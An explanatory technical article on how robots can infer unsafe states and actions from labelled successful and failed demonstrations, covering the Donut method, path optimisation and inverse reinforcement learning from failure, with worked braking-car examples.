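# Learning what not to do: inferring unsafe states from successful and failed demonstrations

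## What labelled successes and failures can tell a learner

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way to teach a robot or other machine a skill without programming it by hand. A person performs the task, a computer records the attempt, and a learning algorithm fits the machine's behaviour to the recording. Most researchers use only successful attempts. Since at least 2011, a smaller number have also used failed attempts, trying to infer from both which situations and actions the machine should avoid.

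People can often do things that they cannot program. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give this as the motivation for imitation learning. They expect it to matter most for robots that work next to people, in manufacturing or elder care, where the person who knows the job may know nothing about robotics. Safety rules pose the same difficulty. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that must keep away from terrain that would flip it over. This rule is hard to write precisely as a function of what the vehicle can measure.

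### States, actions and policies

A demonstration is a recorded attempt at a task, consisting of a sequence of states and usually the actions taken. A state describes the situation at one moment, ideally in enough detail to predict what each action will lead to. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an indoor robot's state consists of laser-scanner readings, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current forward and turning speeds. An action is a pair of commanded speeds. The dynamics are how the state changes under each action, including limits such as braking power. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state.

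Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the most direct way to collect demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard while software records each state and the action chosen in it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest learning method, then adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the person's across all recorded states (for a steering angle, the measure might be the squared difference). This calculation includes no measure of danger. The policy avoids walls because the demonstrator did, and the recorded data support this behaviour only in situations like those the demonstrator met.

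### Why successful demonstrations rarely show danger

Pomerleau ran into the problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover from a drift towards the edge, yet the network will sometimes drift when it drives alone. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and adjusted the recorded steering direction to match.

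Much more data did not close the gap. In 2018 researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, trained a system on 60 days of real driving and found that it could not cope with more complex scenarios it had not seen before (The Register, 2018). They too proposed to synthesise the missing cases by disturbing the expert's driving, even to the point of collision. The October survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists this as a limitation of all variants of behavioural cloning, because training covers the states that demonstrators visited and the policy's own errors lead it into others.

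Small errors can also compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitating policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. It also offers preliminary evidence that good coverage, meaning demonstrations that visit much of the relevant state space, prevents this growth. Careful experts do not provide this coverage near a hazard.

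A state that appears in no successful demonstration may be unsafe, or the demonstrators may have had no reason to go there. More successes may never show which explanation is right, but a failed attempt that passed through the state gives at least some evidence.

### Where the failures come from

Failed demonstrations are easy to find. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, note that failures are unavoidable when people collect demonstrations, because of slips of the hand or something in the surroundings. Novices produce more of them. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, in which feedback on their teaching raised its efficiency by roughly 169 to 180 per cent over unguided teaching. This suggests that untrained teachers fall well short without guidance.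 Some machines are also difficult to control. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, considered a powered wheelchair that cannot move sideways, and they expected its users to fail often.

Examples of failure also come from robots that practise by trial and error, which fail many times before they succeed, and from accident reports and hospital records, which document failures that nobody would stage. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), however, most robot datasets remain strongly biased towards expert successes, and collectors frequently discard failures or label them only coarsely.

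A successful demonstration contains actions worth copying, but a failed one may contain very few. Miyamoto and colleagues warn that simply adding failures to the training set can destabilise learning. A method therefore has to distinguish failures from successes, usually by using labels. Somebody marks each demonstration as a success or a failure, normally as a whole rather than moment by moment.

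### A car that is lost before it hits anything

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall, with no room to steer. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. If it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs at least v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so a car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres.

If the car is 8 metres from the wall at that speed, it can no longer avoid a collision. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car reaches the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. Yet it has not touched anything, and a distance sensor would show 8 metres of free road.

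The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened. Here it is every state with d ≤ 0. The unsafe set contains the failure set plus all states from which no available action can avoid failure, which for this car means every state with d ≤ v²/10. At 10 m/s, a car 8 metres away is in the unsafe set and outside the failure set; a car 12 metres away is in neither. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the braking car for the same purpose and calls the states in between "inevitable collision states". Control theorists call the whole unsafe set the backward reachable tube, because one can compute it by working backwards in time from the failure set. (Usage varies, and some authors call the members of the failure set "unsafe states", so it pays to check the definitions.)

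The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the unsafe set also depends on the car. If a wet road halves the braking power, the stopping distance from 10 m/s doubles to 20 metres, so the state 12 metres from the wall at that speed, which was safe with full braking power, becomes unsafe.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube under a worst-case disturbance and within a fixed time horizon. If gusts or patches of gravel could cut the braking to 4 m/s², the definition assumes that they do, and the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. A horizon that is too short can make states from which failure is unavoidable look safe. With a horizon of one second, the car at 8 metres would be outside the tube, because under full braking it takes 1.1 seconds to reach the wall.

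### Which moment was the mistake?

Suppose a driver starts 30 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, does nothing until 8 metres are left, and then brakes as hard as the car allows. The whole 3.3-second attempt is labelled "failure". But the driver could still have stopped in time during the first 2 seconds, and the collision was certain for the remaining 1.3 seconds, though the car touched the wall only at the end.

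Credit assignment means working out which moments of a failed demonstration caused the failure. In this one, the failure happened because the driver passed the 10-metre point without braking, but the recording looks the same there as it did a moment earlier. The end of the recording is misleading because it shows full braking, which by then was the best thing to do. An algorithm that took every action in a failed demonstration as one to avoid would therefore learn not to brake near walls.

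Prabhakar and Billard observe that a failed attempt often starts well, so the same state can appear in both successes and failures. Its appearance in a success is a reason to consider it safe, but this helps only with states that appear in a successful demonstration. Suppose all the successful drivers braked gently, at 2 m/s², and stopped 5 metres short of the wall. They were travelling at about 6.3 m/s when they were 15 metres away. The only driver recorded at 15 metres and 10 m/s crashed, so that state appears only in a failure, although full braking from there would have left 5 metres to spare.

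A person could watch the recording and mark the moment when things went wrong. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* calls for similar annotations, covering the onset of the failure, its cause and any recovery. Prabhakar and Billard want to spare users this work. An observer might also mark the wrong moment. Someone watching the car would probably point to the screech of the brakes, which comes 0.2 seconds too late.

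The learned failure region is the set of states that a method concludes, from whole-attempt labels, the system should avoid. It may match neither the failure set nor the unsafe set. A region that included every state of the failed attempt above would be too large, while one that included only the final state, at the wall, would give no warning.

### Four things to learn from the labels

Methods differ in what they compute from the labels, and the differences decide what one can do with the result.

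Some methods learn a probability distribution over ways of performing the task, shaped so that failed ways receive little or no probability. The robot then picks its next attempt from the ways that remain. For the car, this would produce speed profiles unlike the one that ended in the wall. The distribution describes how to move but doesn't classify individual states as safe or unsafe, so it offers little help if the car is at 12 metres and 10 m/s for some unrelated reason.

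A reward function scores states or actions, and training looks for the policy that collects the highest total. Inferring this function from demonstrations, instead of copying the actions, is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Osa and colleagues describe it as learning the hidden objectives behind the behaviour. Failures add information about what should score badly, such as contact with the wall or high speed close to it. An algorithm still has to work out when to brake, from a model of the dynamics or by trial. But if the score concerns only the wall, one can reuse it for a car with different brakes.

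One can also learn a boundary between states, represented by a function that is positive on the side to stay on and negative on the other. (A barrier function is a boundary function with an extra condition on how fast its value may fall.) The natural use for a boundary is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The actions can come from any policy or from a human driver. The filter's usefulness depends on where the boundary lies: it intervenes while braking still works if the boundary is slightly outside d = v²/10, but only at the moment of impact if the boundary is at d = 0.

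The last possibility is a value function, an estimate of how well things will go from a given state onwards. For the car, a natural choice is d − v²/10, the distance that would be left after the hardest possible stop. At 10 m/s this is +2 at 12 metres and −2 at 8 metres, so the sign separates the safe states from the lost ones, and the size measures how much room there is. Derajić points out that in avoidance problems such a value can never exceed the distance to the obstacle. It is that distance minus a correction for the dynamics, in this case the stopping distance.

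That value assumes the best possible driving, but a value function estimated from recordings may instead reflect what happened to the recorded drivers. This is another case of the credit assignment problem. If every driver recorded at 15 metres and 10 m/s went on to crash, the estimated value of that state will be low, even if braking could have prevented the crashes.

These categories overlap, since the line where a value function crosses zero is a boundary. The more important contrast is between a reward function, which can describe the hazard alone, and a value function, which incorporates the dynamics. Qadri and colleagues compare learning the unsafe set instead of the failure set to learning a value function instead of a reward function, because in both cases the result is easier to act on but harder to transfer to a different machine.

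### What would count as a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that failure cannot occur, or that it occurs with at most a stated probability. The first kind requires proving that the system's starting state is safe. Qadri and colleagues formally define a starting state as safe if there is a control policy that keeps the system outside the failure set at every later time, with the same policy working against every possible disturbance.

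A full guarantee for the car rests on four assumptions: the wall stands still, the sensors report d and v correctly, the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², and the brakes act without delay. Under these assumptions, if the car starts with d greater than v²/10 and a safety filter applies full braking before d falls to v²/10, the car never touches the wall. Each assumption can be examined, and if one is false, the guarantee no longer applies.

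A probabilistic guarantee needs different assumptions. If a policy completes 300 independent test runs without a collision, we can state with 95 per cent confidence that its collision rate is below 1 per cent, provided the situations it meets in use come from the same distribution as the tests.

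## Two groups of failed attempts: the Donut method of 2011

In 2011 two researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, taught a robot two small skills using only failed demonstrations. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) examined two ways of deliberately avoiding a person's mistakes. The better known one, the Donut method, learns a probability distribution over motions, with a hole where the failed motion was. The name is also a pun on "do not". EPFL's *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011) compares the wrong gesture to the hole and the alternatives to explore to the dough around it.

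A year later, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) explained the reasoning and gave the full algorithm. A failed attempt is an example of what not to do, but it also shows roughly what the person thought would work, so the robot should search nearby. Differences between several attempts suggest how far to search.

### A bell curve with a hole in it

A person guides the robot's arm by hand through a few attempts, all of which fail. The computer records the position and velocity of the joint at each moment. It pools the recordings and fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to the pairs of position and velocity. For any position, the mixture gives a distribution over velocities, which describes what the demonstrators did there and how much they differed.

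A robot copying successes would move at the average of that distribution. To avoid copying failures, Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, by the difference of two:

D(v) = 2 N(v; μ, σ²/a²) − N(v; μ, σ²/b²)

Here v is the velocity and N is an ordinary bell curve with the given mean and variance. The number b is larger than a, so the subtracted curve is narrower and removes probability mainly from the middle. (The total remains 2 − 1 = 1, as a probability distribution requires.)

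An exploration setting ε determines a and b. At ε = 0 the result has a single peak at μ and is close to the original bell curve. At ε = 1 the probability at μ is zero and the peaks lie at a chosen maximum distance from it, which is 3 standard deviations in the article's illustration. The algorithm sets ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the velocities at that position. The robot therefore stays close to the attempts where they agree and moves further away where they differ.

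At each step, the algorithm searches for a nearby peak of the velocity distribution instead of drawing a velocity at random. The robot moves at the peak velocity, reads its new position and repeats the process until it stops or runs out of time. The first search starts from a random velocity, so different trials can end up on different sides of the hole. If a trial fails, the algorithm adds it to the data, refits the mixture and tries again. A person has to recognize when a trial succeeds but doesn't have to score the trials.

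Suppose an arm passes the same joint angle in two failed throws, at 4 radians per second in one and 6 in the other, and a single bell curve is fitted to both speeds. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation and variance are both 1, so ε = 0.5. This gives a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ 1.17. The probability density at 5 falls by half, from 0.40 to 0.20, and two peaks of about 0.235 appear at 4.03 and 5.97.

The first peaks are almost exactly at the two speeds that failed. The hole is at the average of the attempts, where nobody has thrown. If the robot tries 4.03 and misses, the refitted curve has its mean at 4.68 and its peaks at 3.83 and 5.53, so the robot may now try a speed between the original two. The method therefore relies heavily on repeated trials to explore the gap. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, because the formula adds 1 to a variance. Measuring the same two throws in degrees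 per second gives an ε of nearly 1 and first peaks equivalent to about 2 and 8 radians per second.

### Do the failures have to fall on both sides?

Later authors have described a more restrictive method. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) state in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the failures must be "manually clustered" into attempts that overshoot the goal and attempts that undershoot it. Others describe a search confined to the space between two failed attempts.

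The 2012 algorithm has no such requirement. It fits all the attempts together, and its peaks can lie outside their range, as the example in degrees shows. The later descriptions may refer to the other method in *Donut as I do*. The Donut rests on two weaker assumptions, which the workshop paper *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) states: the person is trying to perform the task and tries to correct for failures. Somebody who corrects a short throw will often throw too far next time, so these assumptions make failures on both sides likely but do not require them.

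Grouping would still add useful information. If a throw at 4 radians per second lands short, one at 6 lands long, and the landing point changes continuously with speed, then some speed in between must hit the target. The robot could try 5, check whether the ball landed short or long, and discard half the range. After four trials, the remaining range would be 0.125 radians per second wide. This argument applies only with a single adjustable quantity and at least one failure on each side of the target. It also fails if the outcome can jump, for instance because a post blocks the ball's path at intermediate speeds.

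When every attempt errs on the same side, the attempts don't give a range that must contain the answer. The Donut method also has trouble, but because it searches close to the mean when the attempts are similar. Suppose the robot threw at 3.9 and 4.1 but needed to throw at 5 to reach the basket. The variance is 0.01, ε is about 0.01, and the peaks lie within 0.01 of the mean, so the robot throws at about 4 again. Refitting then lowers the variance to about 0.007, which narrows the next search further. Noise in a real robot would vary the throws a little, but the formula itself keeps narrowing the search around the shared mistake.

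This follows because the workshop paper uses variance between failures to assign credit. If all attempts agree on part of the motion, the method treats that part as probably right, and if they disagree, it treats that part as probably wrong in all of them. This is reasonable when a person knows most of the task and is looking for one detail, but it works poorly when every attempt shares a misconception.

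### Propping up a block and throwing a ball

The two robot tasks each used one joint. In one, the arm had to strike a foam block from below so that it stood on end. The block fell back if it had too little momentum and toppled over the other way if it had too much. In the other, the arm struck a small catapult to launch a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. Both tasks need an accurate velocity at particular moments, so Grollman and Billard thought random exploration was unlikely to succeed.

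Each training set contained two failed demonstrations by members of the laboratory. The robot needed 4.2 trials on average to stand the block up, over ten training sets, and 6.7 to get the ball into the basket, over three. The robot received no score for any trial.

The workshop paper adds a comparison with PoWER, an algorithm that scores each attempt, averages the motion parameters with more weight on the better attempts, and adds random noise. Two cameras measured how close each attempt came to success so that it could be scored. The block's score depended on how near it got to upright, or on how fast it was turning as it passed upright. The ball's score depended on how high it hit the wall relative to the basket's lip. The Donut version in this comparison also used the scores. The figures are the mean number of trials to success, with standard deviations.

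| Task | Donut | PoWER | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 5.2 ± 3.11 |
| Ball | 7.67 ± 0.58 | 11.00 ± 5.29 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

Grollman and Billard call the differences in the means minor and stress the smaller spread, which they attribute to exploring only where the demonstrators were unsure. The evidence for this is thin. The ball results come from three training sets, and the Donut's figure would fit runs of 7, 8 and 8 trials. PoWER normally starts from a success, but here it had to start from failures, with equal noise on every parameter. The workshop paper suggests that basing the noise on the variance between demonstrations might give PoWER a similar advantage. Scores did not visibly help the Donut either, since it had needed 4.2 and 6.7 trials without them. People learned the ball task in about half as many trials as the robot.

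### More than one thing to adjust

A robot with one joint never leaves the positions that people have covered, but a robot with two joints quickly reaches positions that appear in no attempt. The fitted mixture doesn't show what a person would do there. Two donuts close together can also fill each other's holes and make a known failure likely again.

For such tasks Grollman and Billard replaced the mixture with a distribution they call a MultiDonut, defined over the parameters of a whole motion, such as the speed and angle of a golf stroke. It is a broad bell curve around the human attempts, multiplied by one factor per failure, which cuts a hole around that failure. The factor is 1 − exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the failure in units of the hole's width, so it is 0 at the failure, 0.39 at one width and 0.86 at two. Each failure now has its own hole, and because the factors multiply,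 no hole can fill another.

Six people supplied failed attempts, in a simulated golf game and in an abstract search task. When many settings led to success, all the methods did about equally well. On one of the harder tasks, with a single correct setting, holes of equal width reduced the number of trials for four of the six people, for one of them from 446 to 135. For another person they raised it from 13,000 to more than 274,000. The best method overall had no holes and searched around the person's last failed attempt. Grollman and Billard's explanation is that a cluster of failures is ambiguous, since the person may have thought success was near or may have tried everything in that area.

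Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013), in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, applied the MultiDonut to a table-tennis robot so erratic that the same commands could succeed once and fail the next time. Thirteen people made 266 attempts, of which 53 succeeded. Once the algorithm had found successes, it centred the broad curve on them and kept the failures as holes in it. Human attempts were better starting points than random ones when the robot had to learn both launch speed and timing, but not clearly better when it learned only timing. However, the scoring relied on a bell curve fitted to people's earlier successes, so the robot wasn't learning only from failures.

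One experiment gave the Donut method successes without labelling them as successes. In *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures*, Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti transferred 34 recorded human throws to a small humanoid robot with a basket 40 centimetres away. The people had all thrown correctly, but only 11 of the transferred throws went in because the robot's arm differs from a human one. They then generated 15 new throws from each of three data sets, adding every new throw to the data before generating the next. Of the 15, 11 went in when the data set started with the 23 failures, 4 when it started with all 34 throws, and 13 when it started with the 11 successes. The counts are rough because each data set had only one sequence of 15, but adding successes to the failures appears to have made the results much worse. The result from successes alone suggests that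 some of the Donut's benefit comes from trying variations, whether or not the examples failed.

Learning from failures alone has also returned in work on generative models. BaNEL (Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning), which its developers describe on AIhub, trains such a model further using only its failed attempts. It is meant for problems where almost nothing succeeds and each check is expensive, such as finding something potent against a particular protein, where a laboratory must test every candidate. Standard training methods degenerate into random search on such problems, because a score of zero gives them no direction. The EPFL robot was in a similar position, since it had no score.

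### Past motions and dangerous states

With the Donut method, the robot typically fails several more times before it succeeds. It needed an average of 4.2 trials to stand the block up, which means about three more failures, and 6.7 to get the ball in, which means nearly six. Ackerman, in *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, described the robot as just trying different things until it accomplishes the objective. Failures do little harm with a foam block, and Grollman and Billard limit the idea to attempts that are unsuccessful but "non-catastrophic".

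The model also cannot represent the danger facing the braking car of the previous section. It takes the position as given and assumes the robot can choose any velocity at each moment, but a car with limited brakes cannot. Even at 8 metres and 10 m/s, the Donut would still return a preferred velocity, as it does at every position. It also does not distinguish the safer side of a failure from the more dangerous one. If a driver braked too late, the model treats braking even later as just as good a departure from that failure as braking earlier.

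What the robot learns to avoid is therefore a motion that somebody has already tried, not a dangerous state.

### Labelled successes and failures in one optimisation

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, use both labels and plan a path that stays close to the successes and away from the failures. A teacher marks each whole demonstration as successful or failed. The algorithm aligns the recordings in time and computes an average path and a spread for each group. For a single coordinate x at one moment, the cost to minimise is

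(x − m_s)²/σ_s² − w (x − m_f)²/σ_f²

where m_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the successes, m_f and σ_f those of the failures, and w is the distance between the two means at that moment. A further term keeps the path short and smooth, and penalties hold it to any required start, end or intermediate points.

The weight w is a simple form of credit assignment. It is zero where failed and successful attempts coincide, as they often do at the start, so the failures have no effect there, but they repel the path once the attempts diverge. If the successes pass at 10 centimetres with a spread of 1 and the failures at 12 with a spread of 2, then w = 2 and the minimum is at 8, which is further from the failures than averaging the successes would put it.

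If the failures agree more closely, with a spread of 1, this cost has no minimum. It keeps falling as x moves away, and only the smoothness term and the fixed points restrain the path. Close agreement among failures thus strengthens the repulsion, whereas the Donut method treats it as a reason to copy them, because it has no successes to compare them with.

A drawer-closing task shows the benefit. All three failed demonstrations drifted upward at the end, a shared error that could mislead the Donut. Adding one successful demonstration was enough to produce a path that closed the drawer. A comparison method that could only give the failures smaller weights needed two more successes.

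In another test, the robot had to reach past an obstacle it could not detect. Two demonstrations avoided the obstacle and two hit it. A path fitted only to the successes ran between them and hit the obstacle, while a path that also used the failures went around it. When Hertel and Ahmadzadeh supplied only failures for an obstacle task, the robot succeeded after three rounds in which a person labelled its attempts.

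Staying away from past failures did not always produce a better motion. In a handwriting test, the Donut method's path was closer to the successful example than the paths from two standard methods, with a summed squared error of 29 against 140 and 154. But it was the worst of the three at reproducing the strokes' curvature, which matters in writing.

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh note that the failed demonstrations should cover the boundaries of the obstacle to guarantee avoidance. Even that coverage is not enough with their formula, because it penalizes closeness to failures without forbidding it. A strong enough pull from the smoothness term or a required point can still take the path through the obstacle.

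## A reward function that penalises resemblance to failures

The Donut method and the optimisation by Hertel and Ahmadzadeh both produce a motion for the task that people demonstrated. If the goal or the obstacle moves, a reward function is more useful, because the robot can use it to plan a new motion. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by guessing one, computing a policy that collects a high total reward under it, comparing that policy with the demonstrations, adjusting the guess and repeating. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

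In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) use failed demonstrations to reduce this ambiguity. Their method, IRLF, needs a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones, but does not need individual moments to be labelled. To their knowledge, it was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from both.

### Matching one average and leaving another

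The designer chooses features, which are numbers that describe a state and action, such as whether the robot is beside an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm finds the weights. For each feature k, it adds up the values over each attempt, then averages the totals over the successes to get S_k and over the failures to get F_k. The same average for a policy is P_k when the policy starts where the successes started, and Q_k when it starts where the failures started.

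IRLF looks for the policy that maximises

H + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k²

subject to P_k = S_k and Q_k − F_k = z_k for every feature.

H is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are given the states so far. Many policies match the successes' averages, and maximising H selects the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Osa and colleagues explain that causal entropy leaves out randomness in the environment, so the policy gains nothing by visiting states where outcomes are unpredictable. The gap between the policy's averages and the failures' is z_k, and θ_k sets how much that gap counts. The last term keeps θ_k from growing without limit. For a given gap, the best choice is θ_k = z_k/λ, and the two terms then add up to z_k²/(2λ). The objective therefore increases with the square of the policy's distance from the failures' averages, and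 a smaller λ gives that distance more weight.

The algorithm keeps two weights for each feature and adds them to get the reward:

w_k(success) ← w_k(success) − α (P_k − S_k)

w_k(failure) = (Q_k − F_k)/λ

Here α is a step size. If the policy makes less progress than the successes did, the first rule slightly raises the weight on progress. The second rule recalculates the failure weight from scratch each round. A planner, which needs a model of the dynamics, then computes a new policy from the new reward.

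A squared distance grows in both directions, so the second rule pushes the policy away from the failures on whichever side it already is. If an early policy spends 8 time steps beside the obstacle and the failures spent 6, the failure weight is positive and rewards staying there. (The abstract in Oxford's repository entry for the paper describes the problem as convex, which would rule out getting stuck on the wrong side. Maximising a squared distance is not convex in general, and the abstract printed with the paper omits the claim.)

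Lowering λ gradually limits this risk. λ starts large, so the failures hardly count at first, and the algorithm multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1 in each round until it reaches a chosen minimum. By then the successes should have drawn the policy to the right side. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced the schedule because the success weights change in small steps while the failure weights can jump, and this mismatch can make the results oscillate.

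### When the failures also made progress

Suppose the successful attempts average 10 metres of progress towards the goal and 1 time step beside the obstacle. The failed ones average 9 metres and 6 steps. An algorithm that penalised whatever is common in failures would penalise progress. IRLF computes these failure weights as the policy improves and λ falls:

| Policy's progress | Policy's steps beside obstacle | λ | Failure weight, progress | Failure weight, nearness |
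|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 9 m | 2 | 20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 10 m | 1 | 10 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

At first IRLF penalises progress by 0.03, but with α = 0.1 the successes raise the weight on progress by 0.4 in the same round. As the policy approaches the successes, its progress also approaches that of the failures, and this penalty disappears. The penalty on nearness grows, because the successes and failures differ in nearness. If the failures had made 11 metres, perhaps by cutting a corner, the final failure weight on progress would be −0.10. The success weight would then rise until the policy made 10 metres again.

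*Track-and-Complete* (2026) uses the progress made in a failed attempt more directly. It trains a humanoid robot from a single video of a person failing at a task, and keeps the useful motion from before the failure. A vision-language model infers what the person was trying to do and supplies a reward for completing it.

The constraints limit how much IRLF can learn from failures. If successes and failures start from the same states, then Q_k equals P_k, which must equal S_k. The gap z_k is then fixed at S_k − F_k, here +1 and −5, for every policy that satisfies the constraints. The failure terms become a constant, so the final policy is the one that the successes alone would have given. Failures can change the final policy if they start elsewhere or if the designer describes them with different features, which IRLF allows. Otherwise they can only change how quickly the algorithm approaches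 the final policy. That speed can matter a great deal, because if no success touches the obstacle, an exact match requires an infinite penalty on contact, and an algorithm that stops after a fixed number of rounds never achieves that match.

### A grid, a factory and a telepresence robot

Shiarlis and colleagues compared IRLF with the same method trained on successes alone. In the first test, a simulated robot crossed a grid towards a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The researchers wrote one reward function for good behaviour and another for bad behaviour, and generated demonstrations from the policy corresponding to each. They could then score any learned policy on both functions.

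The experiments covered three cases. In the first, the bad reward favoured only collisions. In the second, it also favoured reaching the target. In the third, the good reward left out the obstacle, so its importance could be learned only from the failures. Over 20 runs of 60 rounds each, IRLF scored higher on the good reward in all three cases, but it reduced the score on the bad reward only in the third. In the first, the policy could already learn to avoid collisions from the successes. In the second, IRLF went quickly to the target even though the failures had done so too, as in the example above.

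These runs used five starting states, which successes and failures appear to have shared. In theory the final policies should have been the same, so part of the gain probably comes from faster learning. Plots of the learned rewards support this, since the reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, while IRLF's was low there. IRLF also kept its advantage when the successes came from as many as 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five.

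The second test was a simulated factory with 512 states, in which a system shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. The failures came from a policy that was rewarded for cleaning and painting one of the parts, which the task also requires, but heavily penalised for joining the two. IRLF came close to the original policy's score and did better than learning from successes alone.

For the third test, an expert gave 47 successful demonstrations of driving a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another, in an area 5 metres square. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, in which someone deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features, and the researchers estimated its dynamics from the successful demonstrations.

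The true reward for this task was unknown, so Shiarlis and colleagues used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward to the successes and another to the failures. They treated both as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, IRLF did substantially better on the good reward and about the same on the bad one. But the test shows only that IRLF can recover a reward that another algorithm had inferred from human driving. The researchers left it to future work to run a learned policy on a robot, and they report the results of all three tests as curves, without giving numbers for the size of the gains.

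### A gain can outweigh the penalty

A reward function that penalises danger can still favour a dangerous route if the route makes enough progress. Suppose the final weights are +0.4 for each metre of progress and −0.5 for each step beside the obstacle. A route that spends three extra steps there loses 1.5 points, but if it also gains 4 metres before time runs out, it earns 1.6, so a planner that maximises the total will take it. If the penalty were ten times larger, the route would have to gain more than 37.5 metres, which is unlikely in a small room but possible in a warehouse. A hard constraint forbids the route however much it gains, and some methods try to infer such constraints from demonstrations.

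IRLF's policy adds another problem because it chooses actions at random, giving better ones exponentially higher probability. If the safe action is worth 5 points more than the dangerous one, the policy still takes the dangerous one about once in 150 choices. Over 100 choices, the chance of taking it at least once is 49 per cent. Always taking the best action under the learned reward removes this randomness, but other rewards can still outweigh the penalty for danger.

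Averages can also hide rare events. A policy that behaves like the successes but crosses the bad region once in 100 runs, for three steps each time, averages 1.03 steps beside the obstacle instead of 1. Its failure weight on nearness would be −0.497 instead of −0.5. If successful attempts typically vary by about one step, the average of 47 of them is uncertain by roughly 0.15 steps, five times the difference the algorithm would need to detect. A separate feature for contact would help, since its average in the successes is zero, but the correction is still proportional to a gap of 0.01.

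One remedy is to average over only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1 per cent, instead of over all runs. This measure is called Conditional Value at Risk, and *TW-CRL* (2025) lists several imitation methods that use it. Rare crossings then dominate the average, although estimating it takes enough runs to include some.

IRLF assigns credit to features rather than to moments. In the earlier car example, the successful drivers braked gently and the driver who crashed braked fully for the last 1.1 seconds. If full braking is a feature, its failure weight is (0 − 1.1)/10 = −0.11 per second, so the learned reward discourages emergency braking. A strong enough penalty on contact would override this, but the weight on braking would still be wrong. *TW-CRL* uses the timing of states within successful and failed attempts to learn a more informative reward, and criticises IRLF for not fully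 analysing patterns of failure.

*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) locates failures more precisely by dividing the task. A person names states that every good attempt must pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms, and the learner tries each stretch in turn. If the learner takes too many steps on a stretch, the method adds that attempt to the failures and the person demonstrates only that stretch. The method also replaces IRLF's weighted sum with a neural network. It needed fewer demonstrated steps in three grid worlds and a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states, but none of the paper's comparisons isolates the effect of the failures. The method also treats slowness as failure, though a slow attempt need not be dangerous.

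### Grasping in virtual reality

Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that failed grasps often differ from successful ones only in the last few steps, when the fingers touch the object slightly off a stable position.

Their method estimates how plausible each reward function is, given the demonstrations. For a candidate reward r, plausibility is proportional to the prior probability of r multiplied by

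exp(α Σ Q + β ΔU)

Q is the total future reward that r gives to a demonstrated action, and the sum covers both failed and successful demonstrations. A reward is therefore more plausible if it makes people's actions look sensible, even in failed attempts. ΔU is how closely the policy's preferences match those implied by the successes, minus how closely they match those implied by the failures. Each chosen action implies that it was at least as good as every alternative, which gives a set of inequalities on the reward weights. The algorithm compares the directions of these inequalities to compute ΔU. A sampling procedure makes small random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one based on how plausible the resulting reward is, while a neural network learns the features.

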